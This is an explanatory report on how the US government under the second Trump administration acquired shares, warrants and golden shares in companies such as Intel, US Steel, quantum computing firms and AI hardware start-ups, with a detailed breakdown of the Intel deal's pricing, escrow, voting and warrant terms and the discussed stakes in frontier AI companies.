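# US government stakes in AI and technology companies under the second Trump administration, and the proposed partnership with the American public

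## How Washington became a shareholder in technology companies

Since January 2025, the United States government has acquired shares, or rights to buy shares, in dozens of private companies, many of them in semiconductors, critical minerals and quantum computing. The best known is the chipmaker Intel. President Donald Trump's administration has often paid with federal money that Congress had meant as support without ownership in return. Since June 2026, Trump has also talked about stakes in frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He says this would make the American public their partner.

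### What a share gives its owner

A company divides its ownership into shares. Each share gives its owner a claim on profit, which the company may pay out as a dividend or keep for its own use. The owner can sell the share and can usually vote at the meetings where shareholders elect directors. An equity stake is ownership of part of a company through its shares. According to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, a government with a 10% stake owns 10% of the company and has a proportional claim on its profits and assets, though most real deals are more complex.

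An invented company, Orchard Chips, has 90 million shares that trade at $10 each, so it is worth $900 million. It wants $100 million for a factory, and the government agrees to buy 10 million new shares at $10. Orchard now has 100 million shares and is worth $1 billion, including the new cash, and the government owns a tenth of it. If Orchard pays out $50 million in dividends, the government collects $5 million. The government also gets a tenth of the votes, which it can cast as it likes unless it has agreed to vote a certain way.

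The government has other ways of dealing with Orchard, and they differ mostly in what comes back.

| | What the government puts in | If Orchard thrives | If Orchard fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | $100 million | No repayment | No repayment |
| Loan at 5% | $100 million | $100 million back, plus $5 million a year in interest | Whatever is left for lenders, who come before shareholders |
| Purchase contract | $100 million | Chips worth $100 million | Only the chips that Orchard has delivered |
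| Tax of 20% on profit | Nothing | $10 million in a year with $50 million of profit | Nothing |
| Equity stake of 10% | $100 million | Shares worth $300 million if the price triples, plus a tenth of any dividend | Usually nothing |

The government already has a claim on the profit of every company subject to the corporate income tax, without owning any of them. A stake adds a vote, a claim on one particular company, and an asset the government can sell.

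The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Shareholder State* (2026), which is about minerals companies, gives the usual reasons for taking a stake instead of offering a grant or a loan. A young company with no revenue may be unable to keep up payments on a loan, and a grant may hand too much value to its existing shareholders. Equity lets taxpayers share in the gain if public money makes the company valuable. It also exposes taxpayers to losses, and companies without state backing have to compete against companies that have it.

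In May 2026, about eight months after the Intel deal, Malay Mail (2026) put the government's stake at more than $50 billion, against an investment of roughly $10 billion. The gain exists only on paper until the government sells, and the shares could still fall, though Trump says the country "made" that money. Asked how the government might exit, he suggested selling slowly.

### Dilution, warrants and golden shares

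Suppose an investor held 9 million of Orchard's original 90 million shares, or 10%. After the government's purchase, those shares make up 9% of the company. This drop in existing owners' percentage when a company issues new shares is called dilution. The investor loses no money if the government paid a fair price, because 9% of $1 billion is $90 million, the same as 10% of $900 million.

Giving the government shares does cost existing shareholders money when the company gets no new money in return. Suppose the government had already promised Orchard the $100 million as a grant, and investors had already counted on it in the $10 share price. If the government then asks for 10 million shares in return for the same $100 million, Orchard is still worth $900 million, but that value is now divided among 100 million shares, and the investor's holding drops from $90 million to $81 million. The Washington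 Examiner's *Trump, activist investor in the White House* makes roughly this complaint about Intel, where the government used money that it had already committed. The article allows that the stake could also help Intel's other shareholders, since the government may be unwilling to let a company it partly owns collapse.

A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. If Orchard gives the government warrants for 5 million shares at $10 and the market price later reaches $30, the government can pay $50 million for shares worth $150 million. If the price falls to $6, the government doesn't use them. Other shareholders' stakes are diluted only when the government uses its warrants. Some warrants can be used only after a specified event, such as the sale of a named factory.

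A golden share lets its holder veto specified company decisions, whatever the share is worth. A holder with no claim on Orchard's profits might still be able to stop the company from moving the factory abroad.

### Government ownership before 2025

Before 2025, Washington mostly took stakes in companies during emergencies. During the Depression, a federal lender called the Reconstruction Finance Corporation bought shares in thousands of struggling banks, and in the Second World War the government directed much of the economy. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Treasury took stakes in banks, insurers and carmakers. Peter Harrell, a former White House economic official, told PBS that the government also received stakes in return for some of the COVID relief of 2020. Congress had passed laws for these rescues. Outside emergencies, Congress had given only a few agencies the power to buy shares,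 notably the Development Finance Corporation, a development bank created in 2018 to invest abroad. Ordinary industrial policy relied on grants, loans and subsidies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, earlier administrations used the same laws that Trump's officials now cite for buying shares, but they used them to support companies without taking ownership.

Commentators often describe the change as a turn to state capitalism, in which the state owns or steers companies that otherwise operate in markets. Ely Sandler points out in *State Capitalism in America* that academic definitions are broad enough to cover almost any government that intervenes in production, even one that only offers tax credits. Sandler uses the term more narrowly, for a government that picks individual companies as national champions, invests in them, brokers their deals and charges for access to its market.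 Joe Biden's administration also subsidised chip factories, but it awarded support through open competitions.

Sandler also writes that before 2025, the government had last taken stakes in several individual firms and actively influenced their value during the Depression and the Second World War. That seems a bit too strong, since the Treasury owned most of General Motors after its 2009 bankruptcy. The clearer break with the past is that the government invested without an emergency. PBS noted that Intel was in no immediate danger of failing when the government bought its stake. Michigan Public (2025) noted that the country faced neither a war nor an acute economic crisis, and attributed the government's motive to competition with China and the race for AI.

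### From the wealth fund order to the AI proposal

The first step was a plan for a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by a state. *Executive Order 14196* (2025), which Trump signed on 3 February 2025, gave the Treasury and Commerce secretaries 90 days to write it. Such funds typically invest a country's income from natural resources, as Norway's and Saudi Arabia's do with oil and gas money. A public wealth fund, the name OpenAI uses for its own proposal, is a sovereign wealth fund whose returns are meant to go to citizens. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to "monetize the asset side of the US balance sheet" (The Conference Board, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Executive Order*, 2025), which means earning money from things the government already owns.

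The order asked for recommendations on a sovereign wealth fund's funding, investment strategy, structure and governance, and for a legal assessment that included whether Congress would have to pass a law. It did not create the fund. The two secretaries delivered a plan by early May, according to CBS News' *Bessent and Lutnick sent plan for U.S. sovereign wealth fund*, but the White House rejected parts of it, and a spokesman said that nobody had made a final decision. Later that month Bessent told an interviewer that Trump had set the idea aside to focus on paying down the national debt. Bisnow's *U.S. Sovereign Wealth Fund On Pause* described the hold as indefinite. The government bought stakes without the fund, through separate departments that each used their own money and their own reading of the law. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations complained that the government still had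 no coherent framework for valuing, managing or eventually selling what it had bought.

The government next took a golden share in US Steel. Japan's Nippon Steel wanted to buy the company for nearly $15 billion, and both Biden and Trump had at first opposed the sale on national security grounds. On 13 June 2025 Trump agreed to allow it if the companies signed a national security agreement, and they completed the deal on 18 June (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, 2025). The agreement gave the government one special share, which lets it block US Steel from changing its name, moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, relocating abroad or closing plants, according to AIST's *Trump Appoints Two Commerce Officials to Oversee U. S. Steel Golden Share* (2025).

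US Steel's charter, quoted by Spotlight PA (2025), is unusually drafted. It requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" for as long as Trump is president, and the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. In November 2025, Trump named one Commerce Department official to exercise the veto and appointed another to the company's board (*Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, 2025). The government is still not a part-owner in the ordinary sense. US Steel is a wholly owned subsidiary of Nippon Steel, and a lawyer interviewed by S&P Global understood the share to involve no equity and to serve only as a basis for the board seat.

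Two months later, on 22 August 2025, Trump announced that the government had obtained a 9.9% stake in Intel. It paid for the stake mainly by converting grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that funds semiconductor manufacturing and research in the United States. This time the government got ordinary shares, enough to make it Intel's largest single shareholder.

After Intel, the deals became routine. In December 2025 the administration announced stakes in a maker of advanced lasers and a minerals company. Reason's *More Republican Socialism* (2025) counted more than a dozen companies with government stakes by then. In May 2026 the government made equity deals with nine quantum computing companies at once, the Cato Institute (2026) reported in a critical review of the portfolio. By June the tracker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* listed 29 deals involving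 direct ownership, more than half of them by the Commerce Department.

Trump then discussed extending the idea to frontier AI companies with reporters on 5 June 2026, on a flight to Eau Claire, Wisconsin (Office of the Federal Register, *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters Aboard Air Force One*, 2026). Asked whether the government might take stakes in AI companies, he first talked about Intel. When asked again, he said there were "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", and that the public would essentially become a partner with the companies. He answered a question about dividends for the public with "We'll see." The transcript doesn't include a percentage, a legal mechanism or any account of who would hold the shares (Senate Democrats, *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One*, 2026).

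A reporter pointed out that Trump's idea resembled a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants leading AI companies to pay a one-time 50% tax in stock into a fund that would distribute the gains. The main difference, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, is that Trump was discussing stakes that companies would give voluntarily.

### Stakes held, announced and discussed

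News coverage uses the phrase "taking a stake" for three different situations. A stake is *held* once the company has issued the shares, or the government has the warrant or golden share. It is *announced* when the two sides have made a deal public but haven't completed it. At that point there is often only a letter of intent, a signed but usually non-binding statement of the terms they expect to agree on. A stake is only *discussed* when officials or executives have talked about one but nobody has published terms.

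Intel belongs in the first group, as does the US Steel golden share, although that share gives the government a veto rather than equity. The government could still lose a stake it already holds. Fortune (2026) reported in August that an Intel shareholder had sued the company's board, the Commerce Department and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, asking the court to unwind the government's position.

The nine quantum deals entered the second group in May 2026, and each company stays there until it issues the shares. Within weeks, Axios listed quantum computing companies among those whose shares the government "now owns", though an announcement alone doesn't show that any of the nine had issued them. The Council on Foreign Relations builds its tracker from announced deals, so its count reflects what the government has agreed to better than what it owns. The payments that Nvidia and AMD make to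 the government from some chip sales to China fit none of the three groups, because they give the government no stake in either company.

The frontier AI companies are in the third group. In July 2026, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea that each leading AI company give the government a 5% stake. Trump had said in June that the talks included "all of them", but days after the report on Altman, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported no such talks with Anthropic. At the end of September, TIME asked Trump why the government did not take shares in the AI labs as it had in Intel. He answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that," according to Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and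 Anthropic* (2026). As of December 2026, the government holds no stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or any other frontier AI company under this proposal, and neither side has announced a deal.

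## The Intel agreement, step by step

Intel was once the world's largest chip manufacturer, but by 2017 it had lost that position to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, and it lost $19 billion in 2024. Its recovery plan relied on a foundry business, which makes chips that other companies design. New factories are very expensive, and the government wanted them built in the United States, so Intel became the largest beneficiary of the CHIPS Act. The government acquired its stake through that support.

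*Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026) gives the fullest public chronology of the deal. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the board and the Commerce Department in a derivative suit, which is brought on the company's behalf. Paisner obtained internal Intel documents before suing, but most of the passages about the board's minutes are redacted in the public version. The dates come mostly from letters, social media posts and filings that anyone can check, and the terms are in the agreement itself, but Paisner's explanation of why the directors agreed is an allegation.

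### What Intel was already due

In the *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024), dated 25 November, Biden's Commerce Department promised Intel its main award of up to $7.8 billion in grants for plants in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. Commerce would pay in instalments as each project reached agreed milestones. If Intel missed the deadline for completing a project, Commerce could hold back payments or end part of the award. Taxpayers also had a claim on some of the upside before anyone proposed shares, because Intel owed the department a percentage of each project's free cash flow (roughly, the cash left after running costs and investment) above a set threshold. According to Paisner, neither the funding agreement nor the CHIPS Act provided for the government owning part of Intel.

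In September 2024 Intel had also won up to $3 billion under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips in a special facility for defence and intelligence uses, including classified projects. Its terms are not public, and Intel refused to give them to Paisner, citing confidentiality.

By 28 June 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion of the main grant and had requested another $850 million that it had earned. Most of the rest depended on milestones Intel had not yet reached.

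In December 2024, a month after Trump's election, Intel's finance chief and interim co-chief executive, David Zinsner, called the funding deal "an ironclad agreement". In March 2025 Trump called the CHIPS Act "a horrible, horrible thing" and told Congress to get rid of it. At the end of that month he set up an office in the Commerce Department to negotiate better CHIPS Act deals, and Bloomberg reported that Lutnick had signalled he could withhold grants already promised. In its next quarterly filing, Intel warned investors that it no longer knew when the government would pay.

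### From the Cotton letter to the signing

On 5 August 2025 Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Intel's chairman, Frank Yeary, about Lip-Bu Tan, who had become chief executive in March. Cotton wrote that Tan reportedly controlled dozens of Chinese companies and had stakes in hundreds of Chinese manufacturing and chip firms, eight of which reportedly had ties to the Chinese military. Tan had also run Cadence Design Systems, which had recently pleaded guilty to illegally selling its products to a Chinese military university. Cotton questioned whether Intel under Tan could meet the security rules attached to its CHIPS Act grant.

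The letter became public the next day. On 7 August Trump wrote on social media that Tan was highly conflicted and had to resign immediately.

Tan met Trump, Lutnick and Bessent at the White House on 11 August. Nobody has published a record of the conversation, so the public account depends on Trump's later statements, which don't quite match. The Wall Street Journal quoted Trump as saying he told Tan that the United States "should be given 10% of Intel" and that Tan replied, "I would consider that." Reuters quoted Trump as saying that Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and "ended up giving us $10 billion".

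Intel's board met on 14, 20 and 22 August, each time with lawyers from the firm Skadden. On 18 August, Intel agreed to sell shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank in a separate deal, which provides a comparison for the government's price. Trump announced the government's stake at a White House briefing on 22 August, and Intel published the terms a few hours later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump says US government will take 10% stake in Intel* (2025). Lutnick signed Intel's *Warrant and Common Stock Agreement* (2025) for the Commerce Department, and Tan signed it for Intel. Trump also signed it, although the contract is between the department and the company.

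The documents show that the president demanded Tan's resignation and that, fifteen days later, the company signed over a stake of almost 10%. Paisner alleges more: that Trump and Tan settled the deal on 11 August, that the directors feared the administration too much to judge it independently, and that their meetings were just for show. Trump's remark about Tan's job is evidence that Trump saw the two matters as connected. The Wall Street Journal quotation is weaker evidence for a finished deal, because a chief executive who agrees to consider a request hasn't yet granted it. The minutes would help to settle this, but the public can't read them.

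Paisner also alleges that Skadden had a conflict of interest, because it had agreed in March 2025 to do $100 million of free legal work for causes the government backed, including work for the Commerce Department. Members of Congress have asked Skadden for records of that arrangement.

### How the price works out

Intel reported the terms to investors in its *Form 8-K* (2025), the filing that a listed American company makes after a major event. The government would pay $8.87 billion from two sources, each funding a separate block of shares.

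| Source of the money | Amount | Shares | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the CHIPS Act grant | $5,695,000,000 | 274,583,000 | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave | $3,174,800,000 | 158,740,000 | $20.00 |
| Total | $8,869,800,000 | 433,323,000 | $20.47 |

Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on the day of the signing, according to Value the Markets' *Trump turns $11.1B in US government funds into a 10% stake*, so the government's price was 17% below the market. The 433 million shares in the agreement were worth about $10.7 billion at the closing price, which gave the government a paper gain of $1.9 billion before it had received any of them.

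SoftBank, a private investor, also got a discount, though a smaller one. Four days before the government's agreement, it agreed to buy 86,956,522 shares for $2 billion, or $23 a share, 12% more than the government paid. The comparison is rough because SoftBank's purchase was earlier and much smaller.

Coverage of the deal uses two different figures of about $11 billion. The $10.7 billion above is the market value of the shares. The $11.1 billion that Intel called the government's "total investment" in its announcement is the $8.9 billion in the new agreement plus $2.2 billion in grants paid earlier. Intel had received those grants without giving up any shares, so $20.47 seems the better figure for what each share cost. Including the grants would raise it to about $25.60, slightly above the market price. The government did also give up its rights to reclaim the $2.2 billion or share in the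 resulting profits, but those rights were worth less than the grants themselves.

The deal closed on 27 August. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing, the company received the full $5.695 billion and issued 274,583,000 shares to the Commerce Department. It put the other 158,740,000 into escrow and releases one share for every $20 it receives in Secure Enclave money. Under the agreement, Commerce has no ownership, voting or economic rights in the escrowed shares until they are released. The government therefore held 274.6 million Intel shares after the closing, about 63% of the 433.3 million reported in headlines.

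If the government never pays some of the Secure Enclave money, for any reason, Commerce gets half of the shares still in escrow without paying for them, and Intel cancels the other half. If the government paid nothing under Secure Enclave, it would still get 79 million extra shares, and its average price per share would drop to about $16.

Sources differ on how the 9.9% figure is calculated. Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) describes it as a percentage of Intel's fully diluted shares, which include shares the company may still have to issue. Paisner measures it against the shares that existed on 28 June 2025, before the new ones. On that basis, the government would own about 9% of the enlarged company. Intel has issued more shares since then, and Intel (2026) reported 5,044 million outstanding on 17 July. The government's 433 million would be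 8.6% of that, or less if some are still in escrow.

### Did the government pay anything?

On 25 August, three days after the signing, Trump posted "I PAID ZERO FOR INTEL". Intel's announcement describes the deal as a government purchase of shares at $20.47 each. The opening clauses of the contract that Lutnick signed instead describe the shares as "appropriate compensation" to the government for making the payments, and as a condition of its willingness to make them. On that wording, Intel gave up shares to get its grant money.

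Trump's "zero" is wrong as a cash figure, since Intel received $5.695 billion on 27 August. But the stake added almost nothing to federal commitments, because the government had already awarded Intel the money, with no shares in return, before Trump took office.

Whether the deal hurt Intel's other shareholders depends mainly on what Intel would have received in grants without it. Paisner argues that the government only promised to pay what it already owed, so Intel gave away almost a tenth of the company for "no meaningful consideration". He cites Trump's post as an admission of this. The argument is strongest for the $850 million that Intel had already earned by June. It is weaker for the remaining $4.8 billion or so of the main grant, because Intel still had to reach milestones to collect that money, and in July Tan announced that Intel was slowing construction in Ohio, one of the funded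 sites.

Besides the money, Intel got looser terms. The amendment it signed at the closing removed the milestones once Intel had certified that it had spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs. It also ended the government's claim on free cash flow and any workforce requirements that went beyond the law. Intel still can't use CHIPS Act money for dividends, share buybacks or facilities abroad. It also faces limits on expanding chipmaking in certain foreign countries, on joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities, and on deals that would give prohibited buyers control of the company. If Intel breaks these rules, it may have to repay some or all of the awards.

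Whether Intel made a good bargain depends on how much this freedom was worth and how likely the grants were to arrive without a deal. No public figure exists for either. If the administration was going to withhold the money, Intel's directors could reasonably have preferred selling shares at a discount to getting nothing. But defending the deal this way means counting relief from the government's own threat as a benefit to Intel, and Paisner objects to the threat itself.

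The government also gave up its share of the projects' cash flow and most of its power to withhold money if the factories fell behind schedule. In exchange it got Intel stock, whose value depends on the whole company. Intel no longer loses grant money if it finishes a factory late, though its share price may fall.

Intel was much more cautious in its filing than in its press release. It told investors that the deal diluted existing shareholders because the government was buying below the market price, and that other public bodies might now want shares instead of giving grants. Intel earned 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, and it warned that having Washington as a large shareholder could expose it to foreign subsidy laws. It also warned that a court or another part of government could later find the deal unauthorised. The accounting was unusual enough that Intel published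 its next quarterly results as preliminary while it consulted the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### The promise to vote with the board

Intel describes the government as a passive owner, with no seat on the board and no governance or information rights. The shares carry votes, although Value the Markets called them non-voting. The Commerce Department has agreed to vote them at any shareholder meeting for the directors and proposals that Intel's board recommends, and against any others.

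The agreement lets Commerce vote as it likes on anything that would breach the agreement or the warrant, or would badly damage Intel's ability to carry out its obligations under them. The widest exception covers proposals to end, unwind or otherwise "materially and adversely impact" Intel's relationship with the federal government, including any of its departments. Commerce also never has to vote in a way that would break the law.

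That last category could be large. A shareholder resolution to stop selling a certain product to the Pentagon seems to fit, and so might one telling Intel to challenge a federal rule in court. The text doesn't specify how serious the damage to the relationship must be. On ordinary business, such as electing directors or approving executives' pay, Commerce has to vote with the board.

This arrangement protects Intel from a government that might want to replace its directors, but it also makes it harder for other shareholders to remove a director, because they start with several per cent of the votes against them. Paisner argues that this gave the board a personal reason to approve the deal, and that it could have issued non-voting shares instead. Those would have kept both the government and the board from gaining influence, so Paisner has a point whether or not anyone threatened Intel. Intel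 acknowledged that the arrangement reduces other shareholders' voting influence. The reduction is smaller than the full headline stake would cause, though, because Commerce can't vote the shares in escrow.

The voting promise also covers only votes. It doesn't stop a president from calling Intel's chief executive, or from demanding his resignation, as Trump did before the government owned any shares.

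### What the warrant deters

Commerce also received a warrant for 240,516,150 shares at $20 each, about 5% of the company. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%, and only until 27 August 2030, five years after the closing. Intel's *Prospectus Supplement* (2025), which registered the government's holding for possible resale, explains that an internal reorganisation doesn't trigger the warrant. Intel could put the foundry into a subsidiary, and even sell 49% of it, without triggering the warrant.

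If Intel sold a majority of the foundry when its shares stood at $63, the government could claim the $43 difference between that price and the warrant's $20 exercise price on every share in the warrant, a total of about $10.3 billion. Intel would choose whether to pay in cash or in new shares of the same value, and its other shareholders would bear the cost either way. At the share price on the day of the signing, the penalty would have been $1.2 billion. The penalty rises with Intel's share price, regardless of what the foundry is worth.

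Intel designed the condition to discourage a sale or spin-off of the business. Briefly's *Intel's deal with Trump includes penalty for selling fabs* quotes the company's side describing the warrant as "a little bit of friction" against a move the government did not want. If the warrant works as intended, the government never uses it and it expires worthless.

The warrant deters a sale, but it doesn't require Intel to invest in the foundry or keep it competitive. In the prospectus, Intel lists the risk that it might pause or abandon 14A, its next generation of manufacturing technology, if it can't find a major outside customer. That wouldn't trigger the warrant, because Intel would still own the foundry. The old grant milestones gave Commerce some power over whether Intel finished its plants, but the August deal removed them.

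### What the stake has been worth

Most published valuations multiply Intel's share price by 433.3 million, which assumes that the government has already received all the escrowed shares. The table gives that figure and the value of the 274.6 million shares that Commerce received at the closing. If the government has sold nothing, its holding is worth something between the two figures, depending on how much Secure Enclave money it has paid.

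| Date | Intel share price | Shares issued at closing | All 433.3 million shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | $24.80 | $6.8 billion | $10.7 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | $139.63 | $38.3 billion | $60.5 billion |
| 27 October 2026 | $93.74 | $25.7 billion | $40.6 billion |
| 4 November 2026 | $58.27 | $16.0 billion | $25.2 billion |
| 3 December 2026 | $63.06 | $17.3 billion | $27.3 billion |

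The June price comes from Hupp (2026), in *Intel (NASDAQ:INTC) Trading Up 6%*, and is consistent with the Wall Street Journal's figures for the stake. The Journal valued the stake at $61 billion at its peak and about $41 billion in late October, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Ehsan (2026), in *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*, calculated nearly the same October value from the closing price on the 27th.

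That number was out of date within days. On 29 October Intel reported that its third-quarter revenue had risen 21% from a year earlier, to $16.5 billion, and its net income had fallen 18%. It also forecast lower revenue for the fourth quarter and a drop in its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) from 43% to about 37% (Xinhua, 2026, *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct*). The next day the shares fell by as much as 30.3% (Europa Press, 2026, *Intel se desploma hasta un 30% tras perder 11.441 millones de dólares*). They were trading at $58.27 on 4 November (Garza, 2026, *Intel (NASDAQ:INTC) Stock Falls 3.8%*).

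By 2 December Intel was 58% below its highest price of the past year, according to Moadel (2026). The shares rose to $63.06 the next day, then fell again (*Intel Aktie* (2026)). At $63.06 the full block was worth about $27 billion, less than half its peak value but about three times the $8.9 billion in the agreement.

The government doesn't appear to have sold any shares. The agreement barred it from selling before 27 August 2026 without Intel's consent, and by then the share price was already well below its June level. The Wall Street Journal's October figures still showed the government holding the full 9.9%, and Ehsan assumed that it had sold nothing. No sale had been reported by early December.

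A sale would be easy to notice, because Commerce can sell only through broadly syndicated offerings, in which several banks place shares with many investors, or through similar public sales such as government auctions. Commerce could also borrow against the shares. Intel has to help with an underwritten offering, in which banks handle the sale, only if it covers at least 15% of all the shares in the deal, including those under the warrant. That is about 101 million shares, worth $6.4 billion at the 3 December price. Intel doesn't have to help with more than two such offerings in any twelve months. Buyers would face an unusual risk because, according to the prospectus, they probably couldn't sue the government for misleading statements made in the sale.

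## Stakes in smaller chip, quantum and AI companies, and other government claims

The government's stake in Intel came mostly from money for factories, while its stakes in smaller technology companies have mostly come from a separate $11 billion that Congress provided for chip research. Biden's Commerce Department had promised most of the research money to shared research institutions, including $7.4 billion for Natcast, a nonprofit that would run a national semiconductor centre. Trump's Commerce Department cancelled awards worth about $7.8 billion, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The department now offers research money directly to companies in return for shares.

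### From application to shares

The office in charge of this money belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency best known for measurement and technical standards. The office opened a general call for proposals in September 2025 and widened it in April 2026. NIST's amended *Broad Agency Announcement* (2026) allows American companies, universities and nonprofits to apply with projects that cost at least $10 million.

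The applicant first submits a white paper outlining its proposal. Officials reject proposals with too little technical merit or bearing on national and economic security, and invite the other applicants to send a detailed technical plan and budget. Officials give security the most weight when they choose among these plans, but they also consider whether a deal offers "sufficient return to the taxpayer". The company may have to provide that return as shares, warrants, licences to its intellectual property, royalties or part of its revenue. The rules don't set a percentage or a method for valuing a company, and the office negotiates each contract separately.

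The April amendment also created an Investment Fund, through which the office can invest in a company as a whole instead of paying for a particular research project. Only officials can choose this path, and they do so if they think a direct investment would do more for innovation or is more likely to earn a positive return. The company then submits its accounts, cash-flow projections and a list of its major shareholders, much as it would for a private investor.

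Many deals first become public as a letter of intent, which gives the maximum amount the company might receive. The department then checks the company's finances, technology and foreign connections. If it approves the deal, the two sides sign a final award. Under that agreement, the company issues shares or warrants, and the department may pay the cash in stages.

xLight, a Californian start-up, took six months to get from the letter to the final award. It is building a free-electron laser as a light source for the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. On 1 December 2025 NIST announced a non-binding letter of intent for up to $150 million, in return for $150 million of equity. The two sides signed the final award on 2 June 2026, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026). The percentage isn't public, but Bowden (2025),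 in *Semiconductor Company xLight to Receive $150M in Federal Incentives*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the stake could make the government xLight's largest shareholder.

Companies commonly seem to give a dollar of shares for each dollar of support. The department made the same exchange with USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company that got its money from the CHIPS Act's factory programme. GAO found that the company gave equity worth $277 million for a $277 million award. That makes the award closer to a share purchase than to a grant. GAO also found that the company gave warrants worth about $302 million for a $1.3 billion loan.

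Shares in a private company have no market price, so it is hard to check whether the department pays a fair price for them. GAO examined the department's documents but published no details of the equity terms for xLight and several other companies, because the information is proprietary.

### The quantum deals

Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to attempt some calculations that are impractical on ordinary machines. Companies are trying several incompatible ways of building them, and nobody yet knows which will work best. The Commerce Department decided to back several approaches at once.

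On 21 May 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent worth $2.013 billion with nine companies, listed in NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies*. IBM would get $1 billion to set up a subsidiary that makes quantum wafers, and GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker, would get $375 million for a quantum factory. Atom Computing, D-Wave, Infleqtion, PsiQuantum, Quantinuum and Rigetti would each get up to $100 million, and Diraq up to $38 million. The department would take a minority, non-controlling stake in each company.

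Five of the nine companies had final awards by 8 September: GlobalFoundries, Rigetti, D-Wave, PsiQuantum and Quantinuum. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached* that their awards total $775 million. That was less than 40% of the total announced in May, mainly because IBM was not among the five.

Company filings show that D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum each gave the department shares worth their full $100 million award at signing, although about half of the cash depends on milestones they have yet to reach (Ivezic, 2026, *CHIPS Act Quantum Equity*). By contrast, Intel's Secure Enclave shares stay in escrow until the company receives the money.

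If one of the three misses all its remaining milestones, it will have given up $100 million of stock for roughly $50 million in cash, unless its agreement provides for returning some shares. The risk isn't only technical. For projects with several phases, NIST makes later funding depend on performance, the project's "continued relevance" to NIST's priorities, and whether money is available. The department has also withheld research money before. GAO describes a company with a Biden-era award for research on chip packaging that completed milestones between May 2025 and February 2026, received no payment for them, and stopped work. That company had not given the government shares, as a quantum company in the same position would have.

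GlobalFoundries has since agreed to give the US government a larger stake on different terms. Under a plan announced on 14 October, Japan will provide up to $21 billion to finance two new plants in New York State, but the Commerce Department will get about 4% of the company. The chief executive said this would raise the government's holding from about 3% to about 7%. Trump valued the stake at more than $2 billion, while Ehsan calculated its value as about $1.8 billion from the market price on 27 October.

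### SandboxAQ, Extropic and other AI companies

SandboxAQ, a start-up backed by Nvidia, combines AI with simulations of physics and chemistry to search for new materials. The Commerce Department announced a $500 million award to the company on 17 June 2026, the largest in this group for a company whose main business is AI (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Definitive Agreement with SandboxAQ*). The money pays for research on replacements for the "forever chemicals" used in chip plants, on catalysts, on magnets without rare earths and on batteries for backup power.

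The government gets a minority stake, which Skadden's *SandboxAQ Announces Agreement With US Department of Commerce* (2026) describes as non-voting. Skadden, the law firm that advised Intel's board, also advised SandboxAQ. According to Quantum Computing Report, the department will also receive royalties when SandboxAQ licenses its formulas to manufacturers. The government could therefore earn something from a successful chemical even if the shares did badly.

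Nobody has published what percentage of SandboxAQ the stake represents. At a fair price, $500 million would buy 10% of a company worth $5 billion after the investment, or 20% of one worth $2.5 billion, so the award alone isn't enough to estimate the stake. It's also unclear when SandboxAQ issued the shares. NIST wrote that the department "will receive" them. Eight days later, NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Definitive Agreement with I-Pulse* used the past tense about a stake in I-Pulse, a maker of power semiconductors with a $250 million award, so the government clearly holds that stake.

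Extropic, which designs AI hardware, had only a letter of intent for up to $75 million on 29 July 2026, when the department announced seven such letters worth $874 million in total. Many AI methods need random samples, which ordinary chips have to imitate with a great deal of arithmetic. Extropic's chips draw on the thermal noise in their circuits instead, which the company hopes will use far less energy. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* describes the planned stake as minority and non-controlling, without giving a percentage, and notes that the department still had to complete its checks and approve the award.

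Several of the other companies in the July deals also make parts for AI systems. Kepler could get up to $245 million for a new kind of AI memory, and GlobalFoundries could get up to $300 million for optical connections placed next to AI processors. The table gives each deal's terms as of its latest announced stage.

| Company | Business | Award | What the government gets | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
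| SandboxAQ | AI for discovering materials | $500 million | Non-voting minority stake and royalties | Final agreement, June 2026 |
| Extropic | Low-energy AI chips | Up to $75 million | Minority stake, voting rights not stated | Letter of intent, July 2026 |
| Kepler | AI memory | Up to $245 million | Minority stake, voting rights not stated | Letter of intent, July 2026 |
| xLight | Light source for chipmaking | $150 million | $150 million of equity, percentage not stated | Final award, June 2026 |
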